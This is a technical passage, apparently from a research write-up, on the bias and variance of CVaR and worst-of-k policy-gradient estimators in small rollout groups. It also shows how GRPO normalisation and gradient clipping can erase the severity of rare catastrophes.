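The theorem assumes continuous rewards with positive density at the quantile. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, make similar assumptions and find the same rate for a gradient that uses the sample median. Discrete rewards violate the continuity assumption. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to them, but consider the violation unimportant in practice. They trained a Tetris player on discrete scores without any visible problem, but they used 1,000 games per update at α = 0.05, which put about 50 games in the tail.

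### Groups of up to 20 rollouts

If αG is at most 1, then ⌈αG⌉ = 1 and the threshold is the lowest reward in the group. Only the worst rollout is at or below the threshold, and its weight is zero because its reward equals the threshold. Suppose α = 0.05 and the two lowest rewards among 16 rollouts are 0.1 and 0.3. The threshold is 0.1, so the worst rollout gets a weight of (0.1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0. The other 15 are above the threshold and also get 0.

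The estimate is zero for every group of up to 20 rollouts at α = 0.05, and for every group of up to 100 at α = 0.01. A nonzero estimate requires α to exceed 12.5% at G = 8 and 6.25% at G = 16. Averaging over more prompts or steps doesn't help, because every term is zero. Adding smooth noise to the rewards doesn't help either, because the lowest noisy reward is still the threshold. Capping the rewards at this threshold also fails, because it makes them all equal.

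The failure does not contradict the bias theorem, which describes large groups. It also differs from the bias of the plug-in CVaR estimate, which is too optimistic at these group sizes but still changes with the rewards.

### From 21 to 64 rollouts

In larger groups, the threshold lies above at least one rollout, and the average of the sampled gradient has an exact form. Write k for ⌈αG⌉. If the reward is continuous, then once the k-th lowest reward is known, the k − 1 rollouts below it are independent draws from the part of the distribution below that point. The sampled gradient therefore averages

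((k − 1)/(αG)) · E[ ∇CVaR_U(R) ]

where U, the true percentile of the threshold, has a Beta distribution with parameters k and G + 1 − k. In the normal example, the true gradient is 1 at every tail level, so the factor (k − 1)/(αG) is the share of the gradient that the estimate recovers on average. The table gives this share at α = 0.05.

| G | Threshold ṽ | Rollouts with nonzero weight | Average share of the true gradient |
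|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | lowest reward | 0 | 0% |
| 21 | second-lowest | 1 | 95% |
| 32 | second-lowest | 1 | 63% |
| 40 | second-lowest | 1 | 50% |
| 41 | third-lowest | 2 | 98% |
| 64 | fourth-lowest | 3 | 94% |

The share jumps because αG grows steadily while the number of usable rollouts increases only when G reaches 21, 41 and 61. Increasing the group from 21 to 40 rollouts would therefore halve the average update. Dividing by k − 1 instead of αG would remove the jumps in this example, but the update would still correspond to a random tail level, which averages 9.1% at G = 21 and 6.2% at G = 64.

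### A catastrophe that either happens or does not

In the catastrophe example, with rewards of −L or 0, let K be the number of catastrophes in a group of 64. The threshold is the fourth-lowest reward. If K is 0, all rewards equal the threshold, so all weights and the gradient are zero. If K is 1, 2 or 3, the threshold is 0 and each catastrophe gets the weight −L/3.2. If K is 4 or more, the threshold is −L and the gradient is zero again, because the catastrophes have zero weight and the successes, which lie above the threshold, don't contribute.

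When p is below α, the true CVaR is −Lp/α and its gradient is −(L/α)∇p. On average, the sampled gradient equals this true gradient times the probability that at most two of the other 63 rollouts are catastrophes.

| Catastrophe probability p | Groups of 64 with a nonzero gradient | Average sampled gradient, as a share of −(L/α)∇p | True CVaR gradient, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.2% | 100% | 100% |
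| 0.01 | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 38% | 100% if p falls, 0% if it rises |
| 0.1 | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |

For catastrophes much rarer than α, the gradient estimate is almost right on average, though at p = 0.001 only one group in 16 contributes to it. The bias is largest near p = α, as with the estimate of CVaR.

### When failures are more common than α

The true gradient is zero in the last two rows of the table. Once p exceeds α, CVaR stays at −L, and reducing p from 0.2 to 0.1 does not change it. Because the objective is flat there, even infinitely many rollouts would give a gradient of zero. When αG is at most 1 and CVaR has a slope, the problem comes from the estimator instead.

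Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call such a flat stretch a tail barrier in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its outcomes all have the same value, and the CVaR gradient vanishes if β exceeds α. According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), a small α and discrete rewards make a vanishing gradient likely. Luo and Delage note that researchers who assume continuous rewards in their analyses often overlook the problem.

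Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target, and its shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. The longer route has the better CVaR. An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned to take it, because during training up to 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and got the same low return. The few successful episodes had returns above the threshold, so they did not affect the update, a problem the paper calls blindness to success.

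Training can still escape by accident. If a sample happens to contain unusually few failures, the estimated quantile lands above the barrier and the failures in that sample get negative weights. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening within n updates with N episodes each is at most

n · e^(−2N(β−α)²)

For a million updates with 400 episodes each, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability that any update has a nonzero gradient is below one in ten million. Nonzero gradients are more common in smaller samples, and at the same α and β, about one in 55,000 pass-or-fail groups of 64 has one. But in groups of up to 20 the gradient is always zero, because the estimated quantile is above the barrier only if the group contains no failures to make less likely.

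A trainer who cares only about the worst 5% of rollouts should be indifferent between failure rates of 20% and 10%, so the zero gradient is correct for that trainer. Few trainers are indifferent, because the failure rate has to fall to 10% before it can reach 1%. Greenberg and colleagues therefore start training with α at 1 and gradually lower it to its target. With groups of 16 and the standard estimator, this schedule would work only until α reached 6.25%, after which the estimated gradient would be zero.

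### Gradients that do not vanish in small groups

Instead of estimating the gradient of CVaR, a trainer can differentiate the average value of the plug-in estimate. In a group with αG at most 1, this value is the expected lowest reward, E[R_(1)], a case of the min@k objective. It changes whenever the policy makes bad outcomes more or less likely, so its gradient is generally not zero. As a score-function gradient it reads

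∇E[R_(1)] = E[ R_(1) · Σ ∇log π(y_i|x) ]

where the sum covers all G rollouts. This version is noisy because it gives every rollout the same weight. To reduce the noise, the trainer can subtract a separate baseline for each rollout, namely the lowest reward among the other G − 1. This baseline does not depend on the rollout in question, so the expected gradient stays the same. For every rollout except the worst, the lowest reward among the others is R_(1), and the difference is zero. For the worst rollout it is R_(2), which leaves a weight of R_(1) − R_(2), the worst reward minus the second worst.

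Repairing the sampled CVaR gradient leads to almost the same result. The estimator vanishes because it compares the worst rollout with itself, so the obvious repair is to take the quantile for each rollout from the other G − 1. In groups with αG at most 1, the worst rollout then gets the weight

(R_(1) − R_(2)) / (αG)

and all others get zero. In the group of 16 with lowest rewards 0.1 and 0.3, the worst rollout gets (0.1 − 0.3)/0.8 = −0.25. This leave-one-out gradient is the gradient of the expected minimum multiplied by 1/(αG), which is 1.25 at G = 16 and 5 at G = 4. It follows the expected minimum, and the division by αG makes the steps larger as the group gets smaller.

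The choice of software can make a similar repair without the user noticing. NumPy's quantile function interpolates between neighbouring values by default. For 16 rollouts at α = 0.05, it puts the threshold three quarters of the way from the lowest reward to the second-lowest. The worst rollout then gets a weight of 15/16 · (R_(1) − R_(2)), very close to its weight in the gradient of the expected minimum. So of two programs that claim to implement the same CVaR gradient, one can improve the expected minimum at G = 16 while the other does not train at all.

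Luo and colleagues apply the leave-one-out idea to another measure of risk, the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent returns. They compare each return with the remaining n − 1, which are independent of it, and obtain an unbiased gradient. This works because the Gini gradient requires only an average over the comparison returns, which a sample estimates without bias. CVaR requires a quantile, so leaving one out does not remove its bias. The lowest of 15 rewards, for example, falls on average at the 6.25th percentile of the true distribution, but its percentile varies widely from sample to sample.

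In the catastrophe example with G = 16, the leave-one-out gradient is nonzero only if exactly one rollout fails, because with two or more failures the worst and second-worst rewards are equal. Its expected value is −(L/α)∇p multiplied by (1−p)^15, which is 99% at p = 0.001, 86% at p = 0.01 and 46% at p = 0.05. At p = 0.2 the factor is still 3.5%, although the true CVaR gradient is zero. This error is useful because the gradient, which is nonzero in about 11% of groups at this p, still pushes the failure rate down where CVaR is flat.

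### Why constant group sizes do not guarantee convergence

The convergence theorem of Tamar and colleagues requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that training can reach any policy, and the step sizes multiplied by the bias to have a finite one. With a step size of 1/i at update i and a constant bias, the second sum is also infinite, so the groups have to grow during training. Tamar and colleagues show that (log i)^4 samples at update i are enough, or about 450 at the hundredth update and 2,300 at the thousandth. They describe this rate as slow.

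In *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, Prashanth (2014) reaches the same conclusion for an agent that minimises one cost while keeping the CVaR of another below a limit. He sets the batch size at update n to C·n^δ and excludes δ = 0, which would keep the batch size constant, because the bias of the CVaR estimates and gradients must vanish in the long run. His other algorithm avoids batches by updating a running estimate of the quantile after each episode.

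These conditions are a limited guide to a real training run. With C = 16 and δ = 0.1, a batch grows from 16 to only 32 by the thousandth update. That meets Prashanth's requirement, but at α = 0.05 the standard gradient would be zero for roughly the first ten updates and would rest on a single rollout for the rest. The conditions are also only sufficient for convergence to a local optimum of CVaR, so a constant batch may still produce a good policy. Levy and colleagues came close to the best CVaR with constant batches of 10. But with constant groups of 16, a leave-one-out gradient optimises for the expected minimum, which can favour the policy with the worse CVaR.

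### How noisy the gradient is

Levy and colleagues bound the variance of the gradient of their plug-in CVaR by a constant times

M² / (αn)

where n is the batch size and M the largest possible gradient of a single example's loss. The noise thus depends on the number of tail examples, αn. They also show that the gradient from a batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected plug-in value, though not of CVaR.

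Neither result carries over directly to language-model training, because Levy and colleagues differentiate the losses themselves. Their examples come from a fixed dataset, and changing the parameters changes the loss on each example. If αn is at most 1, their update follows the gradient of the worst example's loss, so it can improve the model on that example without comparing it with others. A language-model trainer usually cannot differentiate the reward of a finished rollout. The parameters affect which rollouts occur, so the gradient estimate has to multiply scores by reward differences, and a limit on loss gradients does not limit the size of either factor.

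A similar rate does hold for the score-function gradient if the true quantile is known. Let B be the range of the rewards and S the largest possible norm of a score. Each rollout then contributes a term of norm at most BS/α, and contributes it only with probability α, so the variance of the average over G rollouts is at most

B²S² / (αG)

For language models S can be very large. The score of a rollout is the sum of the scores of its tokens. Because the token scores are uncorrelated, their average squared norms add up to that of the rollout's score, which therefore tends to grow with the length of the rollout.

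In the normal example, concentrating on the tail makes the gradient estimate much noisier. At α = 0.05 and G = 64, the CVaR gradient has a standard deviation of 0.84 when the true quantile is known, while the ordinary policy gradient has a standard deviation of 0.18 with the true mean as its baseline. Both gradients have a true value of 1. The variance of the CVaR gradient is therefore about 23 times as large, close to 1/α = 20. Greenberg and colleagues also say that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α. They prove that drawing rollouts directly from the tail and reweighting them, a form of importance sampling, would reduce the variance by at least that factor if the quantile were accurate.

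## Which tail objectives can a small group estimate without bias?

No formula that uses a fixed number of rollouts can estimate CVaR without bias for every reward distribution, though a better formula can reduce the plug-in estimate's upward bias. A related objective, min@k, is the expected worst reward among k independent rollouts. It has an unbiased estimator as long as k is no larger than the group, so the group size limits how far into the tail the objective can reach.

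### Why CVaR has no unbiased estimator

The catastrophe example, whose CVaR is −L · min(1, p/α), is enough for a proof. Take any estimator, however elaborate, and let T(s) be its value for a particular sequence s of catastrophes and ordinary outcomes. A sequence with K catastrophes has probability p^K (1−p)^(G−K), so the average of the estimator is

E[T] = Σ T(s) · p^K (1−p)^(G−K)

where the sum covers all 2^G possible sequences. Multiplying out the brackets turns every term into a polynomial in p of degree G, so the average is a polynomial of degree at most G. The true CVaR is not a polynomial. It stays at −L for every p between α and 1, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, whereas CVaR moves from 0 to −L as p rises from 0 to α. The two functions therefore differ for some p, and there the estimator is biased. Larger groups can make the difference smaller,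 but no finite G makes it zero.

The proof uses one direction of a theorem that *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) attributes to Kolmogorov (1950). A function of p has an unbiased estimator from G yes-or-no outcomes if and only if it is a polynomial in p of degree at most G.

An unbiased estimate of the CVaR gradient is impossible for the same reason, at least when the weight on each rollout depends only on the rewards in its group, as it does in language-model trainers. In the catastrophe example, the average of such an estimate is ∇p times a polynomial in p of degree at most G − 1. The true gradient is −(L/α)∇p when p is below α and zero when p is above it, and no polynomial can be a nonzero constant below α and zero above it.

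The proof assumes that p could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trainer who knew that p never exceeds α could divide the group's mean reward by α. The result is −Lp/α on average, which is the correct value for every such p. Assumptions about the shape of the tail can make other unbiased estimates possible. Without such knowledge, a trainer who needs an unbiased estimate has to choose a different objective.

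### Estimating the expected worst of k

In the catastrophe example, the worst of k rollouts is −L unless all k avoid the catastrophe, so min@k is

−L · [1 − (1−p)^k]

This is a polynomial of degree k, so by Kolmogorov's theorem it has an unbiased estimator if and only if k is at most G.

The estimator is unbiased for any reward distribution. Any k of the G rollouts are k independent rollouts, so their lowest reward equals min@k on average. Averaging over all subsets of size k keeps the same expected value and reduces the variance. Such an average is called a U-statistic, and Hoeffding derived its large-sample variance in 1948.

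The weights can be computed without listing the subsets. Walder and Karkhanis derive them for the opposite objective, max@k, the expected best reward among k rollouts. For pass-or-fail rewards, max@k is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With the rewards sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th is the best of a subset if the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 rewards below it. This is true of C(i−1, k−1) of the C(G, k) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

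The lowest of several rewards is minus the highest of their negatives, so changing the sign of every reward turns one estimator into the other. It also reverses the order, which replaces i − 1 by G − i:

estimate of min@k = Σ [ C(G−i, k−1) / C(G, k) ] · R_(i)

For a group of four with k = 2, the weights from worst to best are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. If the rewards are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the estimate is 0.3. This is the same as the average minimum over the six possible pairs, since three have a minimum of 0.1, two have 0.4 and one has 0.7. With k = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and with k = G it gives the lowest reward in the group.

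When αG is at most 1, the plug-in CVaR estimate is the lowest reward in the group. This is an unbiased estimate of min@G but a biased estimate of CVaR.

Drawing the subsets with replacement reintroduces bias. *CARM* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics, evaluates models by whether all of k responses are correct, and draws these k responses with replacement from a pool of 16. The same response can be drawn more than once, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 16 fresh attempts are all correct with probability 18.5%, but this procedure gives an average score of 34% at k = 16. *CARM* states that its figure is a with-replacement statistic. Sampling without replacement would remove the bias.

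### What tail level a group can reach

Min@k and CVaR both average the outcomes with weights that depend on their percentile. For CVaR the weight is 1/α below α and zero above it. Min@k gives the outcome at percentile u a weight of

k (1−u)^(k−1)

which is highest for the very worst outcomes and declines smoothly. To compare the two, we can choose k so that they agree on a uniform reward. The worst of k uniform rewards averages 1/(k+1) and CVaR is α/2, so they agree if

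k = 2/α − 1

For α = 0.05 this requires k = 39, which is more rollouts than most groups contain. Even then, min@39 weights outcomes differently from CVaR. It gives the very worst outcomes a weight of 39 instead of 20, gives less weight than CVaR to outcomes between the 1.7th and 5th percentiles, and puts 14% of its total weight on outcomes above the 5th percentile, which CVaR ignores.

The formula has a second justification that does not depend on uniform rewards. Min@k is exactly the average of CVaR over tail levels drawn from a Beta(2, k − 1) distribution, whose mean is 2/(k+1). Levy and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition, called a Kusuoka representation, to extend their bias bounds from CVaR to other worst-case objectives. For k = 39, the mean tail level is 5%, but the central 90% of the distribution runs from about 1% to 12%.

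For catastrophes much rarer than 1/k, the more relevant match is k = 1/α, which makes Min@k (close to −Lkp) agree with CVaR (−Lp/α). The table shows the lowest tail level that each group size G can reach under the two matches, with k = G.

| Group size G | Tail level α matched on a uniform reward | Tail level α matched on a very rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
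| 16 | 0.12 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 0.061 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

If rewards vary smoothly, a trainer who wants the worst 5% but has groups of 16 thus gets an objective closer to the worst 12%. In the earlier comparison, policy A has a loss of 100 with probability 0.05, and policy B has a loss of 70 with probability 0.2. B has the better CVaR, but min@k ranks B above A only if k is at least 24, which requires groups of at least 24.

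*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends min@k to any set of weights on the ranks of k sorted rewards and derives an unbiased gradient for every choice. A trainer could, for instance, average the three lowest of 16 rewards. Each rank contributes a Beta density to the weighting of percentiles u, and together these densities can form any polynomial in u of degree up to k − 1. Kolmogorov's theorem limits a group of G rollouts to degree G − 1, so a weighted average of outcomes has an unbiased estimator from such a group if and only if its weight function is a polynomial of at most that degree. CVaR has no such estimator because its weight function is a step.

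A polynomial with negative weights on some ranks can approximate the step more closely than min@G, but training on it is risky. For example, twice min@16 minus min@8 recovers 78% of the true tail loss in the catastrophe example with p = α = 0.05, compared with 56% for min@16 alone. But it gives negative weight to every outcome above the 16th percentile, so a policy could improve its score by making its typical answers worse.

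Even with ordinary weights, larger values of k give noisier estimates. For uniform rewards and groups of 16, the standard deviation of the min@k estimate is 35% of its average at k = 4, 54% at k = 8 and 94% at k = 16. Parmas and colleagues tested their gradient estimator on a one-dimensional problem with a normally distributed action, where they could compute the exact gradient of the 20% CVaR. Raising k brought the average estimate closer to this gradient but increased the variance of the estimates.

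For rare catastrophes, changing k hardly affects the relative noise in the min@k estimate. In the catastrophe example with small p, Hoeffding's formula gives a standard deviation of about 1/√(pG) times the true min@k. The plug-in CVaR has the same ratio, so removing the bias doesn't make up for a lack of catastrophes in the sample.

### Turning the estimate into advantages

For any subset of k rollouts, the lowest reward times the sum of the k scores is an estimate of the min@k gradient. Averaging this estimate over all subsets of size k gives rollout i's score the weight (k/G) · u_i, where u_i is the average lowest reward of the subsets that contain rollout i. The averaged estimate is unbiased but very noisy, so the trainer subtracts from u_i a baseline that does not depend on rollout i.

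Walder and Karkhanis recommend a baseline that compares each subset containing rollout i with the same subset without it. For max@k, the rollout's advantage is then the average change it makes to the best reward, which is never negative. With the signs flipped, the advantage is the average change it makes to the worst reward, which is never positive. For k = G, this advantage gives the gradient of the expected minimum from the previous section.

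The gradient is unbiased, but Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that the advantages are not centred (they do not average to zero). In the min@k version, the update pushes down every rollout that has any weight. A push shared by all rollouts cancels out on average, but it adds noise in a small sample.

The obvious correction, subtracting the average advantage of the other rollouts, biases the gradient because those advantages were computed from comparisons that included rollout i. Takashiro and colleagues confirmed the bias in a bandit problem, a one-step choice among actions with known rewards. As they averaged more batches, up to a million, the error of this version stayed roughly constant, while the errors of the unbiased versions kept shrinking.

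Their solution is the leave-two-out baseline. To compute the baseline for rollout i, they remove it from the group and recalculate the advantage of each remaining rollout j by comparing it with the others. Each comparison leaves out both i and j, so it must draw its k − 1 rollouts from the other G − 2, which limits k to at most G − 1. This limit raises the tail level matched on a uniform reward from 2/(G+1) to 2/G. For a group of 4, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but for a group of 64 it barely changes.

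The result has a simple form. If v_i is the average lowest reward of the subsets of size k that do not contain rollout i, its centred advantage is

u_i − v_i

These advantages sum to exactly zero in every group. For the group of four with k = 2, they come out as follows.

| Reward | Reward minus group mean | Uncentred min@2 advantage | Centred min@2 advantage, u_i − v_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
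| 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.15 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 1.0 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.2 |

The centred min@2 advantage is the same for rewards of 0.7 and 1.0, because in this group neither is the lower reward in a pair unless they are paired with each other. The ordinary advantage is three times as large for 1.0 as for 0.7.

Existing GRPO code can produce the same update up to a scale factor. If the trainer replaces each reward by (k/G) · u_i and then subtracts the group mean, the weights are those of the centred estimator multiplied by (G−k)/G, as Takashiro and colleagues show for max@k. This factor shortens the step without changing its direction, unless k = G. In that case every u_i is the lowest reward in the group, so subtracting the mean makes every weight zero.

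Suppose a group contains one catastrophe, with a reward L below the others, which are all equal. The catastrophe then has a centred advantage of −L, and each other rollout has L/(G−1). The min@k gradient weights these advantages by k/G, so it is exactly k times the ordinary policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. Training on min@k therefore has the same effect as training on the mean with k times the step size, provided that a group almost never contains two catastrophes and rewards don't otherwise vary. The objectives differ once ordinary rewards vary or several catastrophes occur in the same group.

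### What the training experiments show

Most experiments with these estimators train language models on the best of k samples. Walder and Karkhanis trained the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 16 rollouts per prompt. On a mathematics benchmark, training Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy slightly, from 22.2% to 20.7%. Changing k therefore steered the model towards the targeted part of the reward distribution.

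Walder and Karkhanis also tested an earlier method by Tang and colleagues, which sets k equal to the group size G. It reached only 44.8% with 16 attempts, even though it optimised that quantity. They presume that high variance is the cause, since there is only one subset of size G to average over. A trainer who sets k = G to reach as far as possible into the lower tail would face the same problem.

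The evidence for centring comes from Takashiro and colleagues, who trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion. Compared with the uncentred estimator, centring improved the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts by 2.4% on Llama and 5.2% on Qwen, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. They also report that centring reduced gradient variance on the Llama model by 77.4% at the end of training, using a proxy calculated from the Adam optimiser's running averages of gradients and their squares.

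The reduction may be smaller for a risk-averse trainer. Takashiro and colleagues used k = 2, and the worst of 2 corresponds to a tail level of about 0.67, which covers most of the distribution. In their bandit tests with eight samples per batch, the leave-two-out baseline helped most at moderate values of k. When k was close to the batch size, few comparisons remained and the baseline became noisy.

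The estimator remains unbiased after the change of sign, but training may behave differently. Walder and Karkhanis found that a higher k made the model's outputs more varied. Variety helps when only the best attempt counts but hurts when only the worst does, so training on min@k would probably make the outputs more uniform. A more uniform policy may be safer, but it also produces fewer unusual rollouts from which to learn about remaining failures.

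Published work on language models appears to use the worst of k mainly for evaluation. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025), for example, trains mathematics models with a different objective and then measures the lowest score among k responses. At k = 32, its method raised this score by 6.1 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 7.8 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. Parmas and colleagues come closer to training on the low ranks by combining a reward based on the best members of each group with a length penalty based on the bottom ranks. They report much shorter outputs with little loss in solved problems. But answer length varies in every group, so this experiment doesn't test whether the method can handle rare catastrophes.

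Two common training practices also bias the gradient: dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, and taking several steps on the same rollouts without a correction. Reusing rollouts introduces bias because after the first step they no longer come from the current policy. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) derive the correction for max@k, which multiplies each subset's contribution by k probability ratios, one for each of its rollouts. Computing the exact sum over subsets takes too much computation, so they use an approximation that is accurate if all the ratios are close to 1.

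### Imitating a larger group with multilevel Monte Carlo

A trainer who wants CVaR itself could try to obtain the average result of a large group without always paying for one. Multilevel Monte Carlo does this with a random group size. Let V(n) be the average plug-in estimate from n rollouts. The value for a large group equals the value for a small group plus a series of corrections, one for each doubling:

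V(n) = V(n₀) + [V(2n₀) − V(n₀)] + [V(4n₀) − V(2n₀)] + … + [V(n) − V(n/2)]

The estimator computes only one of these corrections, chosen at random, and divides it by the probability of choosing it, so that on average the whole series is included. In the version of Levy and colleagues, the group doubles once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, and so on up to a cap, which takes the remaining probability. If J is the number of doublings and q(J) its probability, then

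estimate = plug-in(first n₀ rollouts) + [ plug-in(all) − average of plug-in(each half) ] / q(J)

Levy and colleagues apply this formula to gradients as well as to values. The average number of rollouts per prompt is n₀ · (1 + log₂(n/n₀)). With n₀ = 16 and n = 1,024, the average is 112. Half of the prompts get 32 rollouts, a quarter get 64, and one in 32 gets 1,024.

The estimator is unbiased for V(1,024), which still differs from CVaR, so it does not contradict the impossibility proof. The proof also applies only if the number of rollouts is capped. Without a cap, the bias could vanish, but each further doubling would add n₀ to the average number of rollouts, making that average infinite.

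The estimator needs few rollouts on average, but its variance is high because a correction that has a probability of 1/32 is multiplied by 32 when it occurs. In the catastrophe example with p = α = 0.05, suppose 1,024 rollouts contain 51 catastrophes, 20 in one half and 31 in the other, an unremarkable split. The plug-in estimate from all 1,024 is −0.996L, and the two halves average −0.891L. The correction of −0.105L becomes −3.4L after division by 1/32, although no outcome can be worse than −L.

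The multilevel estimate in this example has a bias of about 5% of L and a standard deviation of about 80%. An ordinary group of 112 rollouts, the same number the multilevel estimate uses on average, has a bias of 17% and a standard deviation of 22%. The ordinary group is much more accurate for a single prompt. If the trainer averages over more than about 25 such groups, the multilevel estimate becomes more accurate because its bias is smaller.

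Levy and colleagues proved that for convex losses the multilevel gradient needs close to the smallest possible number of gradient evaluations. In their experiments, however, it did worse than ordinary batches with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate, because its variance was higher. There was also little room for improvement, because batches of 10 were already enough. The experiments do not cover the case where the bias changes which policy looks better. The uneven group sizes would also be a practical problem. With 8,192 rollouts, enough to give 512 prompts 16 each, the multilevel scheme would cover only 73 prompts on average, and two or three of them would use more than a quarter of the rollouts.

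## Does the severity of a rare catastrophe survive in a group-based update?

Standard GRPO does not preserve the severity of a rare catastrophe. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so a lone catastrophe gets the same advantage whether its penalty is 1 or 10,000, and training can then favour behaviour that is far worse on average. Subtracting only the group mean keeps the severity in the advantage, but the update then depends on rare, very large gradients, which safeguards in the training code reduce.

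### The cap on a lone failure

Suppose one rollout in a group of G loses L and the others all earn the same reward. The loss lowers the group mean by L/G, so the failure lies L(G−1)/G below the mean and each other rollout lies L/G above it. The standard deviation is L·√(G−1)/G. Dividing by it cancels L, and the advantages are

−√(G−1) for the failure and +1/√(G−1) for each of the others

When one answer fails and the rest of the group scores the same, the failure's normalized advantage is −1.7 at a group size of G = 4, −3.9 at G = 16 and −7.9 at G = 64. In a group of 16, it is −3.9 whether the answer scores 0.01 below the other 15 or destroys a customer's database.

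Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that in a group of G rollouts, no rollout's advantage can exceed √(G−1) in size, whatever the other rewards are. They also describe how a catastrophe affects the rest of the group. Two ordinary rollouts whose rewards differ by d have advantages that differ by d/σ_r, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and a catastrophe makes σ_r very large. With a loss of 10,000 in a group of 16, σ_r is about 2,420, so the advantage gap between a solved task (reward 1) and an unsolved one (reward 0) shrinks to 0.0004. The update then makes the failure less likely and all the other rollouts more likely, good or bad.

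To measure this loss of contrast, Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 rollouts, scored by a reward model, and shifted one reward in each group. A shift of 4 standard deviations of the whole reward stream left 14.5% of the original contrast among the other 15 rollouts, and a shift of 16 left 3.6%. Their remedy passes each reward's distance from a robust centre through a bounded function before normalising, which preserves 52% of the contrast at the larger shift. They designed it for scoring errors, where the size of an outlier should be ignored. For a real catastrophe, it would preserve more of the differences in task reward among the other rollouts but still discard the catastrophe's severity.

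Normalisation can also undo a risk-averse objective. If a trainer implements min@k by transforming the rewards in GRPO code that still divides by the standard deviation, a catastrophe among 15 equal rewards again gets an advantage of −3.9 for every k below 16. Any other transformation that keeps the failure below the rest gives the same result, because the group has only two reward values and normalisation discards the distance between them.

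### Reckless and careful rollouts

The cap is most harmful when risky behaviour usually earns slightly more than careful behaviour. Suppose that half of a policy's rollouts are careful and earn 0. The other half are reckless and earn 1, but each also has a 0.001 probability of incurring a penalty of 10,000. Reckless rollouts therefore earn −9 on average. A risk-averse trainer has even more reason to avoid them, because a policy that is always reckless has a CVaR of −199 at α = 0.05.

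A single parameter, the log-odds of being reckless, controls the choice. At even odds, the score (the derivative of the log-probability with respect to this parameter) is +0.5 for a reckless rollout and −0.5 for a careful one. The true gradient of the mean reward is −2.25, so gradient ascent on the mean reward makes reckless rollouts less likely.

With G = 16, more than 99% of groups contain no catastrophe. In these groups the reckless rollouts have higher rewards, and the normalised update averages +0.48, towards recklessness. In the remaining 0.8%, the catastrophe gets a normalised advantage of −3.9, and the other 15 rollouts, reckless and careful alike, get about +0.26 each. The contributions of these 15 cancel on average, and dividing the catastrophe's contribution by the group size leaves an update of −0.12. So even a group containing a loss of 10,000 pushes towards care only a quarter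 as hard as an ordinary group pushes towards recklessness. Averaged over all groups, the update is +0.48, and the push towards recklessness is about 500 times the push against it.

Raising the loss to a million would not change the normalised update, which depends on how often catastrophes happen. Careful behaviour has the higher mean reward when more than one reckless rollout in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, but the normalised update at G = 16 favours it only once about 16% of them do.

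In a group of two with different rewards, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, normalisation therefore keeps only the sign of the difference. The update in effect counts wins, and a reckless rollout beats a careful one in 999 comparisons out of 1,000. Larger groups retain some information about the size of the difference, but not nearly enough here, since the average update is still +0.48 at G = 64.

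### Subtracting only the mean

Without the division, the expected update has the right direction. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives an estimate whose expected value is the policy gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G. The factor arises because the group mean includes each rollout's own reward. In the example, the expected update is −2.25 · 15/16 = −2.11.

The update from a typical group is far from this average. In the 99.2% of groups without a catastrophe, the update points towards recklessness, by about +0.23. In a group with a catastrophe, the catastrophe has an advantage of about −9,375 and the update averages −293. The average update points in the correct direction only because of these groups, which make up one in 125 and have updates about 1,250 times as large as the others. With 32 groups per batch, 77% of batches contain no catastrophe, and each of those makes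 the policy slightly more reckless.

Trainers commonly protect themselves against huge updates with gradient clipping. If the norm of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, the optimiser scales the gradient down to that threshold. Suppose each update uses one group and the threshold is 1, about four times the size of an ordinary update. The ordinary updates pass unchanged, while −293 becomes −1. The average update is then

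0.992 · 0.234 − 0.008 · 1 ≈ +0.22

and training favours recklessness again. To preserve the right direction, the threshold would have to be above 29, which is too high to offer protection against most other instabilities.

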